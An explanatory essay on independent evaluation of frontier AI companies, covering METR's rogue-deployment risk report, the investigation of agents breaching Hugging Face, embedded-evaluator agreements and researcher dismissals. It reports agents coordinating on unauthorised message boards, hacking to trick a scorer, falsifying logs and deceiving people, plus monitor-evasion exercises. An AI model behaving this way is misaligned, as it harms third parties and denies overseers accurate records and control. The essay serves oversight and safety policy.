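METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. It has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the early tests as informal pilots and notes that METR did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a large grant for testing how well AI systems act on their own.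 METR conducts its reviews under contract and is not a joint body in the strict sense, but the companies decide whether it gets access and have a say in what it may publish.

### Free credits and no fees

Donors pay for most of METR's work, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It also takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. METR used to be open to gifts from individual employees, according to Barnes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and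 that some decline.

METR accepts free access to models and free credits to run them. Credits METR uses up examining the company that gave them are hardly a gift, since it can't spend them on anything else. But METR also uses free credits for its own research and engineering, and it would have to find the money elsewhere if a company cut it off.

METR depends even more on being invited back. It has acknowledged that it needs strong working relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgement in both reviews described below. A reader commenting on one of them wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. A ban on fees cannot remove this dependence, because a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one.

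### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the agents that AI companies use internally, often to write software, could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

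Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, which companies usually keep from customers. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. It also wrote the public report, but the companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose. METR sent them a draft for information a week before the public report came out on 19 May, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

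The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. This gave METR more freedom to publish than assessors had under the contract excerpts OpenAI released in November 2025. Those terms required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and treated even the terms of the agreement as confidential.

Any company could leave the pilot without METR telling the public, until the company approved the use of its information. By then it could have read METR's private report on it. Suppose six companies had joined and METR had found serious problems at two of them, which then left. Readers would have seen a report on four companies with no serious problems and would not have known that two were missing. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the four named companies stayed to the end. METR could have made any departures visible by publishing the list of participants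 at the start, but some companies might then have refused to join.

METR also let the companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it found no such redactions beyond those noted in the text. METR said it dropped some interesting supporting details without telling readers, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment. It said it also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers could not tell which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

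### What METR tested and what the companies told it

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, lists the evidence behind the assessment. Some of it came from public sources, and most of the rest falls into two groups.

| Question | METR's own tests | Information from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agents do? | Benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of them to work out how to mimic sunlight | How staff use agents internally |
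| Would they attempt harm? | Cheating that METR saw in its own tests | Incidents reported privately, training incentives, results of the companies' own experiments |
| Would an attempt succeed? | Tests of models without written reasoning, experiments on misleading reasoning, an exercise inside Anthropic | Monitoring systems, model architecture, statements about training |

METR's evidence about capabilities was the easiest to trust, because METR could give an agent a task and see whether the agent completed it. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they did much worse on tasks that required stealth or strategic judgement.

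METR's evidence on monitoring relied more on the companies. METR concluded that reading a model's written reasoning was likely to reveal misbehaviour, partly because the models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This limit followed from details of the models' architecture, and METR also tested them on four benchmarks without written reasoning. The conclusion also relied on statements that the companies had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. If one of those statements were wrong, a model's reasoning might look clear but not reliably show what the model was doing. Testing the finished model would be a poor way to check this, so METR would have needed the company's training records.

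METR got better evidence about monitoring at Anthropic, where a METR researcher worked for several weeks with access to internal systems and played the part of a misbehaving agent. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors because they have to reason in writing. An Anthropic employee had initiated the exercise separately from the risk assessment, and METR did nothing comparable at the other three companies.

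METR also treated the lack of some kinds of evidence as informative. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. This is reassuring only to the extent that the companies would have noticed such a case and told METR. As in Dye's account of managers who may or may not have information, METR could not easily distinguish a company that had no incident from one that had not disclosed it.

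Overall, METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The assessment was soon out of date. METR published it in May, two months after the period it covered had ended, and OpenAI later disclosed that agents in training had been using unauthorised message boards since that month. METR plans to repeat the assessment, which would help, but a company may make several training and release decisions between assessments.

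### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

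On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in all. They published their findings on 26 August.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe two main sets of records. One was a copy of an unauthorised message board on which the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The other consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and received it several times. They could not run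 the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down after the incident.

They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

The inquiry also changed the explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had initially reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators concluded that most of them were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which the test's designers had included by mistake. A company that believed the first explanation might just store the answers more securely,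 which would do little about agents that were trying to trick the scorer.

### How complete were the records?

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample was a poor basis for judging the whole group because agents that used the board but stayed out of the attack were probably underrepresented. After the investigators noted in a draft that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these.

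This is close to what Grossman and Milgrom would predict. Everyone knew that the transcripts existed, and a published complaint that OpenAI had held some back would have made the company look bad. Hugging Face also had records, outside OpenAI's control, of the attack on its systems. An incident that harmed nobody outside OpenAI would put much less pressure on the company to share its records.

Having two sets of records allowed the investigators to check one against the other. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Even a sample of 100 is quite informative. If a fifth of the activity had been missing, about 20 of the messages should have had no match, and the chance of finding ten or fewer without one would have been

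Σ (k = 0 to 10) C(100, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.006.

Both sets came from OpenAI, so the sample would not have revealed whether someone had removed an agent's messages along with its transcript. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

The agents themselves were another threat to the records. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but a skilful forgery would have been harder to spot. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had also gained extensive control of the system that held the message board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board significantly but could not rule it out. The agents under investigation had tampered with OpenAI's logs apparently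 without anyone at the company wanting them to, whereas people had falsified the Moscow laboratory's data to protect a doping scheme.

The investigators could personally read only a tiny share of the 1,300 transcripts they had. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even a transcript of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would have 180 hours between them, enough for fewer than four transcripts of that length.

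The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators spot-checked the work but could not rule out that the model had lied to them. The number of agents involved in the attack is probably more reliable than the account of their motives, since it rests on messages and transcripts that can be matched. The account of motives depends more on summaries that nobody fully checked.

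### What the inquiry did not cover

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It was reasonable, and the impossible tasks did turn out to matter, but the answer also shifted some attention from the models to the test.

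The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how far the intrusion had gone, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were sound. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier message boards in training and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI published its own report on the incident, which the investigators had not seen beforehand and did not verify.

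These omissions matter a great deal for decisions about training and release. Someone deciding whether OpenAI should resume a training run would want to know what caused the behaviour and whether the remedies worked. The inquiry established only what the agents had done, which is the necessary starting point for such an assessment.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators' private report quoted more than a hundred extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators stated that nothing OpenAI redacted was important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise in the text.

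One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and a law to require it after serious incidents. The investigators called the inquiry an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and supplying data during a busy time. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

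Both views seem largely right. OpenAI shared far more than it had to, and without its consent the public would probably not have had an independent count of the agents or a second opinion on their motives. But the investigators' worry about future invitations is a good argument for the reader's proposal, because an agency with a legal right to investigate would not need an invitation.

### Questionnaires and logs

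The Frontier Risk Report relied heavily on companies' written answers to METR's requests, while the Hugging Face inquiry relied on logs. Through questions, METR could cover four companies at once and ask about matters that may not be logged, such as what a company intended when it trained a model. But employees wrote the answers knowing who would read them. The agents' transcripts were harder to tailor because they existed before anyone at OpenAI knew that outsiders would see them, but they covered only one incident at one company. Neither review examined the records of how managers had decided to train or release a model.

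METR has also done reviews that used less material than either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report. Anthropic could veto publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. Such a review can find gaps in an argument and can get a company to rewrite it. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. But this kind of review cannot reveal a fact that the company left out of the document.

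METR had much more information when it reviewed another section of the August report, on the risks of AI systems automating AI research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and that METR also interviewed employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

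The public could check little of the evidence from this deeper access. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger.

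Companies also have reason to be careful about what they give METR, because it could be stolen. METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which keeps material in a silo within the organisation. These precautions make it safer to share confidential information with METR, but they do not help readers judge conclusions that depend on that information.

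Redactions do more harm in METR's reviews than in a financial audit, where the auditor applies published standards that readers can look up. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity a month after the Hugging Face inquiry, argued that it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. The companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. METR's conclusions therefore depend heavily on judgement, and other researchers need the evidence to decide whether they agree. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, METR can at least dispute a redaction in public without revealing what Anthropic removed, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access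 in AI safety push*.

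## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR can dispute redactions in public under an agreement that also placed six of its staff inside Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed such arrangements in a September 2026 essay, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. He wanted outside evaluators to be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", as quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, and OpenAI added days later that its evaluators, which it calls assessors, should have "editorial independence".

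A company can promise an embedded evaluator access without promising editorial independence. An employee can usually open documents that nobody has pointed out to him and ask colleagues what happened, but he may not publish any of it. An embedded evaluator needs the same freedom to look around and also the freedom to publish, without which he can't tell anyone what he has learned.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside testing of AI, issued an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that sets five conditions. The first is that an AI company may not own or govern the evaluating organisation, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Companies should also admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should be open about their methods and access, speak directly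 with the company's board, and publish after a time-limited redaction process. Redactions may protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. The fifth is that evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other outsiders, and can talk privately with staff.

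More than 200 researchers had signed by October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which now carry out such reviews, so they were partly setting the terms of their own work, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. None of the five conditions includes a power to stop a training run or a release, so a company could meet them all and still ignore what the evaluators found.

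Four days after the letter, OpenAI published its own principles. They included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing began, whereas the Forum's standard was access to whatever a senior employee doing the same work could see. Under OpenAI's approach, an evaluator who finds something unexpected may have to ask for permission to follow it up.

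### The companies' case for secrecy

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that the description of strict control did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval of full reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

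From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. They published it on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

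Some of this secrecy was justified because the researchers had found ways for an agent to escape monitoring, and publishing the details before OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities could have helped someone exploit them. That reason no longer applies once the fix works. It also doesn't explain why the evaluators could not say that a passage was missing, since saying so need not reveal how an exploit works.

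The companies also worry about revealing details of training and computing power, which are commercially valuable. In the post quoted by Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic presents its approach as an exchange in which evaluators see far more than the public can and, in return, publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Another worry is that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival, which is plausible because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

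A ban on working at two companies at once seems a reasonable concession, although it would spread a small number of experts more thinly. Having an employee in the room would harm the review much more, because he would also hear what his colleagues told the evaluators. The fear of leaks justifies controlling what leaves the building more than it justifies controlling what evaluators see or whom they meet. But some secrets are also evidence about risk, and security rules, such as those on laptops, won't settle whether the public should see that evidence.

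On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, Reuters reported.

### The terms compared

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research and Transluce with Anthropic's terms for METR. Its sources are press reports of Anthropic's post, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the statements that Mowshowitz quotes, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

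| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has reviewed and approved |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Open to the evaluator | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts, safety documents |
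| Closed | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | What OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Any further access that OpenAI declines to give |
| Questions | METR assesses risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert control | How good OpenAI's own alignment evaluations are |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI selects; evaluators must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
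| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | Transluce controls the report, but may publish nothing on internal-only models |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Contesting a redaction | METR may say publicly whether it was justified | Apollo may explain how it affects the conclusions | Transluce may say if it mattered, and may appeal inside OpenAI |

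Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous in the table. METR can publish without approval, and its staff can hear from employees whom nobody has selected. The exclusion of model architecture could still weaken METR's work, because its Frontier Risk Report relied partly on architectural details for its conclusion about monitoring. If METR may not see those details in future, it will have to test that conclusion from the outside or take Anthropic's word for it.

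Reports differ slightly on this exclusion. Reuters describes model architecture as off limits, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists "certain model architecture details" among the permitted redactions. Both could be true, but the difference matters because nobody outside Anthropic has checked a detail that METR may not see, whereas a detail that METR may see but not publish is withheld only from readers.

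Narrow categories can also cover the best evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November review suggest. But METR started that review before the October agreement, so it is an imperfect test of the new terms.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier examine a narrow subject and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. Anthropic says that a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish, but evaluators in the lowest tier lack that freedom. Anthropic defends the restriction by saying that newcomers must first learn how its models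 work. This is a good reason for Anthropic to comment on drafts, but a weaker reason to let it block publication.

OpenAI's agreement with METR concerns training more directly than anything announced at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for good results. It can sample checkpoints, records of what the model did during training, and alerts raised by OpenAI's monitors. It can set its own priorities, but only within this run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI and METR also expect to repeat the summer's test of OpenAI's monitoring.

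Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. It will help monitor training runs and correct faults. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its work, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right. An organisation that helps fix a training run is poorly placed to judge afterwards whether the run was safe.

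Like METR, Transluce takes no payment for its work, though OpenAI pays for its computing and provides devices and desks. Transluce lists no clause on ending its pilot early, and the press reports on Anthropic's agreement mention none. It would be useful to know what happens to the findings if a company ends an agreement halfway through, because an exit clause could let the company block them.

### No power to stop a run

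None of the published terms found for these agreements lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Transluce's list does not include that power. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* have headings for scope, dispute resolution, attestation, conflicts of interest and publication, but none for halting anything. Reports on Anthropic's terms describe only a right to publish. The announcements summarise the contracts, so an unpublished clause could exist, but a company that had given an outsider a veto would have had good reason to mention it.

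Transluce has the most promising route to a body that can stop a release, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. It will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can raise concerns with it directly, which makes the committee less dependent on OpenAI's staff for information. However, the committee does not have to act on what Transluce reports, and the public may never learn what Transluce reported.

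Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the same rule had applied to the Hugging Face investigators, they could have published results on only the 5% or so of agents that ran on a released model. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep information about unreleased models private, but decisions about whether to continue training a model or let staff use it concern those same unreleased models.

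### What an employee said

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing anything it learned in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that his team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down a training run. If Apollo can see the monitoring logs and finds the gap, it can report it without OpenAI's attestation, subject to redaction. If it cannot see the logs, it must ask OpenAI. The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating gossip, and a published error would hurt both sides. But it would also have applied to some true stories, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's second-hand account of Microsoft's test in India.

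OpenAI's refusal to attest would tell readers surprisingly little. Suppose that 70% of the damaging things employees say are true and that OpenAI attests to one in five of those. It cannot honestly attest to a false statement, so it refuses all of those too. The chance that a statement is true, given a refusal, is

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.56 / 0.86 ≈ 0.65.

Readers who began at 70% should end slightly less confident. The refusal does nothing for Apollo's case because OpenAI would have refused if the engineer had been wrong. Now suppose that OpenAI must either confirm the statement, deny it or openly decline to answer, and that it denies nine in ten of the false ones. If it declines, the chance that the statement is true rises to

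0.56 / (0.56 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95.

As in Grossman's argument about the closed box, silence becomes informative once an innocent party has an easy way to speak. OpenAI could volunteer denials, and probably would if a false story were about to spread, but the rule as Apollo describes it doesn't require them.

Redaction raises a similar problem. OpenAI may remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. It will be hard to tell whether OpenAI removed evidence for that reason or to protect confidential information, since most unflattering evidence about how a company trains its models is also confidential. Apollo has the right to explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. That should stop OpenAI from reversing a report's apparent meaning, but readers must still trust a conclusion whose evidence they can't see.

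### Companies that pick their own reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and OpenAI also approves the individual reviewers. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". She means that they may soften a report to keep that access, perhaps without noticing.

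A company could also influence the result through its choice, without anyone softening anything. Suppose five competent organisations could do a review, and each, on the same evidence, would reach a damaging conclusion with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If someone picks one at random, the public reads a damaging conclusion 60% of the time. If the company could predict each organisation's conclusion, it would be stuck with a damaging one only when all five agreed, which has probability

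0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08.

No company can predict that well, but it may know which evaluators tend to give developers the benefit of the doubt.

The companies don't seem to have chosen reviewers for leniency so far. Anthropic gave its widest access to METR, which had already criticised Anthropic's risk reports. Mowshowitz, who is critical of OpenAI's terms, calls the company's four partners good picks. Transluce says that OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable grounds as long as OpenAI doesn't apply them too broadly. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its list of updates, so it could keep operating if it lost an invitation and the access that came with it.

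These replies show that the companies have chosen well once, which does not fully answer the objection. A company that dislikes this winter's reports can pick more agreeable evaluators next year. Admitting several organisations at once helps only if they examine some of the same questions. OpenAI gave its four partners mostly different tasks, although Apollo and Transluce will both examine its alignment evaluations and might publicly disagree about them.

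Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to find risks before they reach the public. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, since both kinds of examiner work on site and see internal records. It fits their authority poorly, because bank examiners work for a regulator under a law that the bank cannot renegotiate, while METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation.

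### Six people and a laboratory's output

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks, by comparison, get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. Security companies sell reviews of this kind, so Krell has some interest in there being more reviewers, but the difference in team size partly supports his argument.

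How much six people can find depends on how common the problem is. Suppose one file in 20 shows that staff skipped a required safety check. If the six read 60 files at random from a very large collection, they will find at least one such file with probability

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

That is perhaps a few days' work. Now suppose that the trouble lies in a single decision that left traces in one file out of every 10,000. Reading 2,000 files gives only

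1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18,

and to reach 95% they would have to read about 30,000. A small team can therefore discover a company's bad habits but will probably miss a single bad decision, and the approval of a dangerous training run may be exactly that.

AI agents could do more of the reading, as they did in the Hugging Face inquiry, but Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, called their output often wrong or overconfident. Hiring more people would help, and so would someone who knows which file to open. An engineer who points the evaluators to a particular meeting can save them from reading most of those 30,000 files. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, makes the same point in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that employees "help you find your blind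 spots".

So six people may be enough at Anthropic for some purposes, if employees talk to them as they would to colleagues. Apollo is worse off with the same number, because an OpenAI employee who isn't on the company's approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo about that meeting until OpenAI knows about the conversation.

### Altman's promise

Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, which is strong evidence that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise in this first phase. Von Arx adds that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge.

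OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code, checkpoints and training data, depending on their task.

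The point about standards was fair in January, when Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote that no common framework existed for describing how much access an evaluator has, and proposed one. By November OpenAI could also have used the Forum's conditions, METR's proposals or the terms Anthropic had announced a month before. These were specific enough to copy, although none was binding or had much of a track record.

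The case for patience is stronger. OpenAI's terms have improved since the summer, when METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions. Transluce says it and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027. Transluce will publish which of its requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. That list should be a better test of OpenAI's intentions than the announcement, especially if Transluce asks to speak to people OpenAI did not put forward.

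Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had the same access as employees and were not just "hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had by then dismissed Korbak and two other employees who worked on safety.

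## Dismissals at OpenAI and who may speak to evaluators

In the summer of 2026, Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, and part of his job was to help outsiders understand the company's records. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed him, along with Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A company's power over its staff also gives it power over information, because evaluators often learn from employees that a set of logs exists or what an entry in it means.

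### From a leak to a letter

All three worked on safety. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang and others, arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning. By the summer of 2026 they feared that new designs would let models think for longer while writing less down. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar one. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

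On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", but within weeks the company was investigating the leak. Its security staff questioned several employees and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

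OpenAI said on 1 October that three researchers it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, urging the company to admit outside auditors as promised, keep its models open to monitoring, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). They alleged "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", without saying what it was. They agreed with the letter about monitoring and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

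### What is agreed and what is disputed

Both sides accept that OpenAI investigated the three, that Korbak worked with METR as part of his job, and that Signal played some part in the decision. The researchers say they never received a written explanation, a claim not contested in the note of 9 October. The table lists the main disagreements, based on the accounts in Hindustan Times and in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

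| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
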